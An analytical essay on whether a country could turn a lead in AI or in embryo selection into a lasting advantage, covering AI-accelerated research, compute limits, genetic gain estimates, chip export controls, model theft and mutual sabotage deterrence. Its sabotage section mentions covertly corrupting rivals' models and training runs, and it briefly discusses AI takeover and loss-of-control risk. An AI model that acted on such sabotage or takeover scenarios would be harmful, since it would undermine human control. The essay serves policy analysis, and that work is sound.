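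Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic recently told investors that it might reach the threshold soon. Cotra thinks the company already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

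Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure. This may make it harder to tell how much further the acceleration goes.

### Whether computing power sets the pace

AI progress needs hardware as well as research, and AI can write code much faster than anyone can build data centres. Cotra uses a simple calculation to work out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall rate of progress.

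Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better software, in turn, needs both researchers and experiments. In Cotra's model the two matter equally, so

speed of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

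With a fixed amount of computing power, software can improve three times as fast only if researchers get nine times as much done. Cotra also allows for a smaller increase in software progress, which gives a range of about four to nine times as much research output. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find once researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff report getting about twelve times as much done with the company's internal models. The two figures are close, but Cotra's depends on rough assumptions and the staff's is only their own impression.

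The same equation shows how hardware could hold research back. If researchers became 100 times as productive but had no more computers for experiments, software would improve only ten times as fast. A team can write a test in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for computers to run it. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) makes this objection to forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

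Human work could become a similar bottleneck. In an online discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, one reader considered a team that spends half its time coding. If every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, even instant coding could at most double the team's output.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is already short of computing power. In August 2026, new security rules cut the computing power used to train and test its Astra models by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of uses for it. OpenAI also expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

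METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns either. But OpenAI says its supply of computing power has grown a lot since 2025, so we can't tell from its experience how fast research would go if that growth stopped.

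Whether software progress could keep accelerating without more hardware depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If research effort depended only on the number of researchers, progress would keep accelerating whenever *r* was above 1. If it depended equally on experiments, twice as many researchers would produce only 1.4 times the research effort, and *r* would have to be above 2. More efficient software might also let experiments use less computing power, which would lower the threshold towards 1. Much of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is therefore about how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments that use less computing power.

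### Whether the leader gains more than its rivals

Faster research at the leading company would not by itself make λx positive, because the same tools can speed up its rivals. Suppose a private model doubles the leader's pace of research, while the best model a rival can buy or build makes the rival 1.8 times as fast. In a year, the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes 1.8 years' worth, so the lead grows by only 0.2 years' worth.

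METR's figures are weak evidence that Anthropic is speeding up more than other developers. The estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The delay between leading models and their followers is better evidence because it compares the two directly, and it has shown no clear upward trend.

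If a follower stays the same number of months behind, like the second car on Kokotajlo's ramp, the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower grows in proportion to the speed of progress. A 10 percent lead would then become a hundredfold lead only if progress became 48 times as fast. If progress became six times as fast, the top of the range that Sytsma takes from Eth and Davidson, the lead would grow to only 77 percent. For close rivals to end up a hundredfold apart, progress must therefore speed up much more than sixfold, or the follower must fall further behind in time.

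A shortage of hardware could lengthen the time by which a follower trails the leader, and Sytsma's model may understate this. He left out any direct effect of hardware on research because it is hard to separate from the other effects. Buying more chips does not give a company more human scientists, but if AI did the research, ten times as many chips could let it run ten times as many AI scientists and experiments. The leader would still face harder problems than a follower repeating its discoveries, but a follower with the same knowledge and far fewer chips would work much more slowly.

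### The same loop through children

Sytsma's model does not cover genetics, but a genetic lead could feed itself in a similar way if selected people improved the methods of selection. Suppose each turn of this loop multiplies the lead by *R* and takes 30 years. The lead would then grow each year at a rate of

λ = ln(R) / 30

Doubling the lead in every generation would give a λ of only 0.023, slower growth than the flywheel produced when β and ρ were 0.20. Each generation would have to multiply the lead by 20 to match the λx of 0.10 that Sytsma uses to illustrate an intelligence explosion. His simulations cover 20 years, and the first selected children would barely have started work by then.

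The delay also gives rivals time to copy. Comin and colleagues found that gaps in the use of technologies close at an average of 4 percent a year. If the follower's gap in selection methods closed at that rate, about 70 percent of it would be gone after 30 years. The leader's first selected scientists would then have to restore the lost part of their country's lead in methods before they could add to it.

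Reinvested income would probably not widen a genetic lead much between rich countries. At $16,000 per cycle, one cycle of IVF for each of the roughly 3.6 million children born in the United States every year would cost about $58 billion, or 0.2 percent of national income. Many couples need several cycles, but a rich country that was behind could pay for those too. A poor country might not be able to, and then the leader's higher income could help preserve the gap.

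Iterated embryo selection would make the first gain larger, but the people it produced would still have to grow up before they could improve the method. AI might do that research sooner. If so, progress in selection would depend more on a country's AI than on its scientists' ability, and a genetic lead would be even less likely to feed its own growth.

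## How large genetic gains are and how soon they count

Embryo selection would add roughly 5 IQ points per child if a couple had ten healthy embryos and a polygenic score that explained 10 percent of the variation in intelligence. Few couples have that many embryos, but the newest scores seem to explain more than 10 percent, so 5 points is a fair estimate for a couple who are lucky with their embryos.

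### Where the 5 points come from

The expected gain is the average advantage of the best-scoring embryo over a random embryo from the same parents:

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The standard deviation of IQ, the usual measure of its spread, is 15 points. E(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies on average, which is 1.54 for ten draws.

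IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 15², or 225. If the score explains 10 percent of that variance, the part of IQ it predicts has a variance of 22.5 across the population. Embryos from one couple vary less because they all get their variants from the same two people. If the parents are no more alike genetically than two strangers, the variance among their embryos is half as large, 11.25, which gives a standard deviation of 3.35 points. The best of ten embryos is then expected to be 1.54 standard deviations, or 5.2 points, above the average embryo.

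The table gives the gain for other cases, in IQ points.

| Embryos | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 18.5 |

The last column shows gains close to the most that selection on common variants could produce. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, pooled earlier studies and found that these variants explain at least 33 percent of the variation in test scores, and perhaps 44 percent with better tests. Going from 33 to 44 percent would add only about a point and a half to the gain from ten embryos.

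Each extra embryo also adds less than the one before. With a polygenic score that explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ, going from one embryo to ten adds 5.2 IQ points, and going from ten to a hundred adds another 3.2.

### What couples lose in the clinic

The formula assumes that the best-scoring embryo will become a baby, but it may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Suppose each transfer has a 50 percent chance of success and doctors transfer the embryos in order of their scores. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10 percent of the variance in intelligence, the average gain among the babies born falls from 5.2 points to 3.8. With five embryos, which *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives as the typical number, it falls from 3.9 to 2.2.

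The same analysis estimated smaller gains for two groups of IVF patients after allowing for the number of eggs, abnormal embryos, failed implantations and miscarriages. The best score of 2016 should have been worth about 3 points with ten embryos, but the modelled gains were only 0.39 and 0.68 points. Because the gain is proportional to the square root of *r*², a score that explained four times as much variance would only double these figures.

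Parents also want things other than intelligence for their children. Jonathan Anomaly, who wrote about the network effects of intelligence with Garett Jones, is now communications director of the embryo-testing company Herasight. He told Mother Jones (2026) that looking at an embryo's predicted IQ on its own is "borderline nonsense" and that clients should first consider serious health risks. A couple who ruled out half of their ten embryos on health grounds would have five left to choose from.

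### Accuracy within families

Upbringing is one reason scores predict less well among siblings than among strangers. Suppose parents who carry certain variants also tend to be richer and buy more books. In a study of unrelated people, some of the effect of the books will look like an effect of the variants. But a couple's embryos would all grow up with the same books, so that part of the prediction can't help the couple choose between them.

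Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, measured this loss in 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins from England and Wales. Fraternal twins are as genetically different as ordinary siblings, and being the same age makes their test results easy to compare. About half of the scores' predictive power for ability and education came from differences between families. The best earlier scores explained up to 11 percent of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated people. If half of that is useful for choosing between siblings, the gain from selecting among ten embryos falls from 5.4 points to 3.8.

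The geneticist Sasha Gusev makes the same complaint about scores in general. He writes in *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?* that population-based estimates of genetic effects often contain more confounding than signal. Height is an exception, because confounding accounts for only about 10 percent of the variance in the estimated effects.

Newer commercial genetic scores appear to lose less of their predictive strength when siblings are compared. Among 4,642 pairs of British siblings, a score one standard deviation higher went with a result 0.36 standard deviations higher on a short reasoning test. The figure for unrelated people was 0.41, so the score kept nearly nine-tenths of its strength. One reason may be that its makers left out data on years of schooling, which depend heavily on family circumstances.

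The reasoning test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. This random error makes the link between genes and ability look weaker than it is. The correlation between the two attempts was 0.61, and the usual correction divides the measured link of 0.36 by the square root of that number, giving 0.46. This raises the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 5.8 points to 7.4. Other scientists can't rebuild the genetic score to check it, because the company that sells it keeps the method secret.

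Researchers also disagree about how much further genetic scores could improve. One estimate from sibling studies is that common variants directly explain only about 14 percent of the variation in test results. The commercial score already explains about 13 percent (0.355²) by the same measure, so it would have almost no room to improve. Other researchers think common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40 percent of the variation in ability. Part of the difference between these estimates comes from unreliable tests and part from rare variants, which current scores mostly miss.

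Ancestry also affects how well a score works, which would matter for rivals such as China. Among 136 Americans of East Asian descent, the commercial score was about 59 percent as strong as among Americans of European descent. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could easily be much higher or lower.

### What the companies claim

Nucleus Genomics advertises the largest number. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company said in September 2026 that the best and worst of ten embryos would differ by an average of 14.3 IQ points. The expected gain is about half that, or 7.2 points by the company's own method, because parents without the test would get an average embryo rather than the worst one. Nucleus says its model explains about 19 percent of the variation among siblings. The formula then gives a gain of 7.1 points, so the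 company's figures are at least consistent with each other.

Herasight makes a similar claim. In August 2025, Alexander reported in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* that Herasight's IQ predictor was worth 6 to 9 extra points. Herasight also accused Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions. A third company, Orchid, says it does not test embryos for IQ, but it does screen for intellectual disabilities and autism.

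All of these gains come from models. Nobody has yet followed a group of selected children to see how they turn out.

On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus Genomics change or drop some of its embryo screening claims. It found that the company had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. The decision also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026).

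Selecting embryos by a genetic score can raise average IQ even if the score often ranks a particular pair wrongly. If the score explains 19 percent of the variation in IQ among siblings, the higher-scoring of two embryos will have the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time. A country that selected a million children could therefore rely on the average gain in a way that a couple with one child could not. The watchdog was judging what Nucleus had told couples.

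Independent scientists are mostly unimpressed. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that "we're talking about a very minimal gain." The magazine cites a 2019 paper that put the average gain from screening five embryos at 2.5 IQ points. By the formula, that gain implies a score that explained about 4 percent of the variance in IQ. At 19 percent, screening five embryos would give 5.4 points, so the 2019 figure is out of date. But if half of all transfers fail, the gain falls to 3 points, which is close to the 2019 figure.

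Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that intelligence has no definitive set of genetic markers. This is true, but embryo selection only requires that many slight genetic effects, added together, predict some of the differences between siblings, and they do. Gusev makes a stronger objection in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He points out that the benefit for a trait such as IQ depends only on how much siblings vary genetically and how well a genetic score predicts their differences, and he concludes that the benefit is limited.

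The American Society for Reproductive Medicine decided in December 2025 that doctors should not yet offer polygenic screening as a clinical service because evidence that it works and is safe is lacking. It considers selection for traits such as intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine.

A couple using the best current genetic score to choose an embryo can probably expect a gain of about 3 IQ points from five embryos and 5 points from ten, if half of their transfers succeed.

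### What a country would gain

Suppose 10 percent of a country's births involve selection and each selected child gains 5 points. The average for each year's births rises by half a point. After 40 years, 20 of the 45 cohorts in the workforce have been through the programme:

0.5 points × 20/45 ≈ 0.2 points

The workforce average keeps rising until year 65, when it levels off at half a point.

The effect on exceptional scores is larger. The share scoring above 145 nearly triples among the selected children. After 40 years, those children make up about 4.4 percent of the workforce, so the number of workers above 145 rises by about 8 percent. In a workforce of 170 million, roughly the size of the American one, that is about 19,000 more people. They might make some important discoveries, but a country could also recruit that many from abroad without waiting 40 years.

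In most Western countries, 1 to 3 percent of births now involve IVF. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that embryo selection will probably never be used by more than about 10 percent of the American population, because IVF is so burdensome. If 3 percent of children gained 3 points each, the workforce average would rise by only 0.04 points after 40 years.

Public opinion is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes a study in which 61 percent of people said they were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. People preferred screening for disease when asked in general terms, but when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

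To choose an embryo by predicted IQ, a couple must go through IVF and pay a few thousand dollars more for the scores. In an undated reply to a reader on its website, Herasight said it had served about 80 customers. Use could grow quickly among couples who already need IVF, since patients test their embryos for extra chromosomes or single-gene disorders in 44 percent of cycles. Some can send the data from those tests to a second company for an IQ prediction. Fertile couples would first have to go through IVF and have their embryos tested.

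### Stronger methods and the laws against them

In vitro gametogenesis would provide far more embryos, without the hormone injections and operation now needed to collect a woman's eggs. With 100 embryos and a score that explained 20 percent of the variance in IQ, the gain would be almost 12 points. Failed transfers would also matter less, because the second- or third-best embryo of a hundred is nearly as good as the best. If half of all births gained 12 points, the workforce average would rise by about 2.7 points after 40 years, more than ten times the rise in the ordinary IVF example.

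*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that embryo selection could eventually add one or two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 points. For IQ alone, the upper end looks out of reach. Even with 500 embryos, a gain of 30 points would require a genetic score that explained 87 percent of the variation in IQ, far more than anyone expects DNA to explain. Each embryo also needs a biopsy and DNA test, so at some point testing another embryo costs more than it is worth.

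Progress has been slower than people hoped. When the analysis appeared, researchers were talking about making human eggs from ordinary cells within five or ten years. Ten years later, Conception's laboratory-made human eggs still had not matured.

Iterated embryo selection would also require scientists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, and embryos back into stem cells, reliably and many times in a row. Nobody can yet complete the first step in humans. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of $1 million to $100 million for the cost of the first set of embryos.

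At that price, scientists could not repeat the process for each couple, so the children might not be genetically related to the people who raised them. Crossing the final cells with the parents' own would make the children related to them but undo most of the gain. No one knows what would happen to a person whose score was far outside the range found in living people, because researchers built the scores using data from people within that range.

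Another idea is to choose individual chromosomes before they combine in an embryo. In an ordinary embryo, good and bad chromosomes largely cancel out. Picking the better one from each pair would avoid this, and the same analysis puts the possible gain at about two standard deviations. But reading the DNA of a sperm or an egg normally destroys it.

Gene editing is easier to start than to scale up. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used a custom gene-editing treatment to save a baby, KJ Muldoon, who could not clear ammonia from his blood. According to Mother Jones, they had to change two of the roughly six billion base pairs, or DNA letters, in his genome, in a gene that scientists had studied since the 1970s. If each edit added 0.1 IQ points, a 5-point gain would take 50 successful edits in one embryo. Editors would also have to know which variants cause higher intelligence. A polygenic score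 can help predict intelligence using variants that are merely near the ones that affect it, but editing those nearby variants would do nothing.

Australia, the European Union, Britain and the United States prohibit editing embryos that will become children. Congress also bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, which leaves private investors to fund it. China, which imprisoned He Jiankui, issued regulations in 2025 that could permit "manipulating human reproductive cells" under the supervision of its health authorities. He Jiankui now works on embryo editing at a private laboratory and predicts that China and the United States will both soon allow it for reproduction.

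Two American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, are working on embryo editing and say they will use it only against disease. Preventive started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, does not believe the purpose is medical and says the field's real aim is "baby improvement." Bootstrap Bio, whose founders openly wanted to raise intelligence, shut down for lack of money.

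The law is looser on selection than on editing. Martschenko and Trejo write in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic selection, though with loopholes, while the United States has no rules. They think this is why the leading companies are American. The United States is therefore likely to be the first country to gain from selection, and only because some of its citizens bought the service. Unlike the laws on editing, which slow the leader as well as its rivals, the bans on selection hold back only other countries.

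### Whether AI would arrive first

A child born at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in late 2051, so the first selected children will do most of their early research in the 2050s. Children from laboratory-made eggs would start later. If clinics could offer the method in 2036, which is uncertain, the first scientists born through it would begin work around 2060.

Many people who expect rapid progress in AI therefore think genetics will come too late to matter. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has answered them in the most detail. He left because he thought nobody was intelligent enough to solve the problem, and in late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to argue for raising human intelligence through genetics. In a 2026 *FAQ* on this objection, he concedes that reprogenetics (his word for these methods)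 "is almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years.

His reply starts from the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Suppose the chance is 5 percent in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance of reaching year *t* without AGI is then 0.95^t. Now suppose that more intelligent people would eventually find a way to make the world safe from AGI, and that faster work on genetics would let them do it in year 40 instead of year 50. This would help only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in between:

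0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 5%

If the chance is 10 percent a year, the result is still about 1 percent. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI would probably kill everyone, so for him even a 1 percent reduction in the risk is worth a great deal of money and effort.

By the same arithmetic, genetic selection is much less promising for a government that wants to get ahead of its rivals, because the selected children would need to be at work before AI could replace them. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, there is a 21 percent chance that it will not have arrived by the time a child born now turns 30. With a 10 percent yearly chance, that falls to 4 percent. Such a small chance of a slightly more able workforce probably does not justify a large investment, though a similar chance of preventing extinction might.

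Benson-Tilsen does not accept those yearly chances as forecasts. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of AI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20 percent. If AGI itself were that unlikely by then, most of the children selected today would grow up before it arrived. He argues that AI has improved quickly mainly by learning from what people have already written and shown it, and that people remain well ahead at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up the most important research very little, because writing code was never what held that research back.

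Progress in 2026 makes this harder to believe. AI already seems to be speeding up research at OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to explain as copying. People at OpenAI still decided which ideas to pursue, though, which fits his view that the hardest part of research remains human. But this is evidence from a single year, and his argument holds only if that part remains human for about 25 more.

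Benson-Tilsen also reserves the term AGI for a system that can improve itself and is likely to take over the world soon after someone builds it. A genetic lead could lose most of its value long before then. If AI could do most scientific work cheaply in 2040, a country with 8 percent more people above IQ 145 would gain little from the extra people, even if no one had built AGI by his definition.

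A long halt to AI development would change this. Benson-Tilsen wants one, and he proposes using the time to raise a generation able to solve the problem. A genetic lead could then matter a great deal, because countries would again depend on their own people for new ideas. It could also matter if AI never learned to choose good research questions, since able people directing thousands of AI assistants might be worth more than they are now.

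In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen hopes for wide access to human intelligence amplification (HIA), not an edge for any country. He warns that a small group might misuse a technology that only it could get. If access were as wide as he hopes, nobody would hold a genetic lead for long.

He considers one faster route, raising the intelligence of adults with drugs, brain implants or gene editing in the brain. He would probably switch to it if someone funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that funding, he expects it to take decades too. Researchers can learn which genes matter from people already alive, but they would have to try each adult treatment on volunteers and wait months or years for a result.

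### Results that would change the estimate

Researchers would learn the most about the size of genetic gains by testing children born from selected embryos. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, so the first of these children from its customers will be old enough for useful intelligence tests in the mid-2030s, long before they start work. Simply comparing their scores with those of other children would be misleading, because parents who pay for selection differ from those who do not.

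Failed transfers allow a fairer test because the top-ranked embryo sometimes fails to implant, largely by chance, and the couple may then have a child from a lower-ranked one. Researchers could compare children from top-ranked and lower-ranked embryos, adjusting for their parents' scores. They would need about 140 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and nearly 900 in each to detect a 2-point difference.

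A better score could change the estimate sooner. If an independent team published a score that explained 33 percent of the variation in ability among siblings, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would rise to about 9 points before losses. If the best scores predicted ability little better than they do now, even after researchers added rare variants and used longer tests, Gusev's view that selection has little to offer would look right.

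Gains of 10 IQ points or more would become plausible if researchers made a mature human egg from an ordinary cell and then showed, probably in monkeys first, that eggs made this way produce healthy offspring. This could also attract couples who would never choose ordinary IVF. A method for making dozens of accurate edits in one embryo would matter as much, if any country allowed doctors to use it.

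The estimate depends most on AI. Children conceived using today's genetic scores will be about 13 in 2040. If AI still can't do most research by then, or governments have agreed to stop it, a few more points of intelligence will probably still give those children's country an advantage when they grow up.

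## Whether a leader could shut rivals out

A country that wants to keep its lead in AI has to make copying hard. The United States has concentrated on restricting access to chips, because a rival can download a research paper or a stolen model but needs a factory to make chips.

### Controls on chips

American policy on chip exports loosened and then tightened in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials would instead judge each application separately. The rule caps the number of each chip sold to China at half the number that go to American users. If sellers reached that limit, China would get a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip.

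Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, although it still had permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy top Nvidia chips could also get computing power by renting time on those chips abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had restated in May that sellers need a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies, but a rented chip could belong to a non-Chinese company.

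A new US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts exports of advanced AI chips to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Enforcing it may be difficult. In 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into chips diverted to China. Two years later, lawmakers are asking whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

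There is little good evidence on what the controls have achieved. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data centre company Introl, says the controls seem to have widened the gap in computing power between the two countries. That is plausible, but American companies have also spent far more on hardware, which would have widened the gap anyway.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the wider hardware gap has not yet clearly lengthened that delay. The controls may still have mattered, since Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up completely. The controls also take time to have an effect, because developers can keep using the chips they already have.

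Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Experts cited in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, think American pressure could speed up that switch. They have an interest in saying that the controls will backfire, but Chinese chipmakers do gain the customers that Nvidia has to turn away. Those chipmakers would still have to make enough good chips without ASML's most advanced machines.

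### The cost of turning customers away

Giving up the Chinese market for licensed chips would cost Nvidia almost $10 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. American officials disagree about whether such sales are worth the risk. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department regulates the sales. Officials were preparing for possible Chinese retaliation against the new rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

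A developer could protect its lead by keeping its best model off the market, so that rivals could not train on the model's answers. But it would then earn less money to spend on hardware and learn less from its users. In Sytsma's model, that spending and learning are two of the main ways a lead helps a developer get further ahead.

Suppose the leader and the follower both gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability scale. The leader then withholds its models, which slows the follower to 11 points a year but also reduces the leader's income. If the lost income slows the leader to 12 points a year, its lead grows by a point a year. If it slows the leader to 10, the lead shrinks by a point a year.

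A company that withheld its best AI on its own would also lose customers to competitors in its own country. Withholding would therefore work best if all the leading American developers did it, or if their government made them. Everyone else in the country would then have to work with weaker AI, including the firms whose productivity was supposed to keep the country ahead.

### Stealing a finished model

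A rival that can't buy access might steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cites a RAND finding that the companies were years away from reliable protection against such attackers. These assessments are from 2024 and 2025, so security may have improved since.

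A follower that stole the leader's models would not necessarily catch up. Suppose the follower steals the newest model once a year, needs two months to get it working, and makes no progress of its own. It is two months behind when the stolen model starts working and fourteen months behind just before the next one starts. On average, it is eight months behind, which is about as far behind as Chinese developers already are. Theft would help more if the follower could also improve what it stole, or if the leader had stopped selling its models and followers had fallen much further behind.

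Anyone who stole a model would also need hardware to run it. Brundage expects that if the United States stays ahead, other states will by default not be far behind, and will be limited mainly by computing power. Chip controls can therefore protect part of a lead even after a model is stolen, because they reduce the number of copies the thief can run.

Better security also has a drawback, as OpenAI found when its August 2026 rules took computing power away from its Astra models. If a leader protected itself this way for long, slower progress could cancel out the benefit of secrecy.

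### Sabotage and deterrence

A rival could slow the leader down instead of catching up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's, although North Korea still built nuclear weapons. But in AI, a delay of seven months could eliminate a seven-month lead.

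Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build a theory of deterrence on this weakness in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that saw a rival about to gain a strategic monopoly would fear for its survival. It could secretly sabotage the rival's training runs or, if that failed, attack its data centres. Every major power knows this, so none would dare to openly attempt a monopoly. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

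*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states are already approaching the situation MAIM describes, but that it needs careful management. It recommends that states tell one another which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid false alarms.

If MAIM works, no country can turn a small lead into a permanent one, but critics doubt that it would work. Nuclear deterrence depends on a few fairly clear facts, such as who launched an attack and whether the victim can strike back. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage of AI lacks this clarity. The victim might not know who damaged its training run, and the attacker might not know whether the damage would delay the project for long.

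MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are vague and hard to monitor, and questions whether the threats are credible. AI research speeds up gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when it becomes intolerable. A government would also have to convince a nuclear-armed rival that it would bomb a data centre and risk a war over software that had not yet hurt anyone.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to see what a rival has achieved. Even good spying could mislead. Suppose a rival has 1,000 large AI projects, of which 5 percent are attempts at a monopoly, and spies identify 90 percent of these but also flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. They would flag 45 real attempts and 95 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

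Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had designed a good system for it, so the practical task is to make those threats less dangerous. This is a reasonable answer to people who want to ignore sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threats would keep the peace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis, so poor information might lead to more sabotage.

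Followers can also look for allies. The American controls depend on the Netherlands for machines and on Taiwan for manufacturing, and either government can ask for something in return or refuse to go along. Brundage suggests a different kind of alliance, in which many countries agree on safety standards and punish anyone who breaks them. Punishments would range from tariffs and embargoes to security threats in extreme cases. He thinks this would be safer than improvised attacks because everyone would know the rules beforehand.

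### How the prize drives the race

How hard rivals fight to avoid coming second depends on what they think the winner will get. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this with two countries that each choose between careful development and racing. The country that builds AGI first wins and receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country races, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war. If only one races, the careful country still has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than half.

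When its rival is careful, a country gains by racing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much more winning is worth than losing. Suppose *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. The two cases below have the same average prize, but the gap between winner and loser is smaller in the second.

| What one country can expect | A = 100, B = 40 | A = 80, B = 60 |
|---|---|---|
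| Both are careful | 70 | 70 |
| It races, the rival is careful | 78 | 66 |
| It is careful, the rival races | 42 | 54 |
| Both race | 60 | 60 |

With the larger gap, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 60 instead of 70. With the smaller gap, they face a trust dilemma, in which a country has no reason to race if it trusts its rival to be careful, but will race if it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman (2025) think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because anyone who believes in a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to risk war and loss of control.

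A mistaken belief that the lead will last can therefore cause a race. Governments in the model act on what they expect to win, and overestimating *A* raises that expectation.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary benefits from AI. In the example with the larger gap, racing against a careful rival gains 8 points when AGI arrives. At a 10 percent chance of arrival per round, careful development is worth choosing if it brings about 0.9 points more in ordinary benefits per round than racing does. At 50 percent, it has to bring 8 points more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI approaches, unless the countries also become more afraid of an accident.

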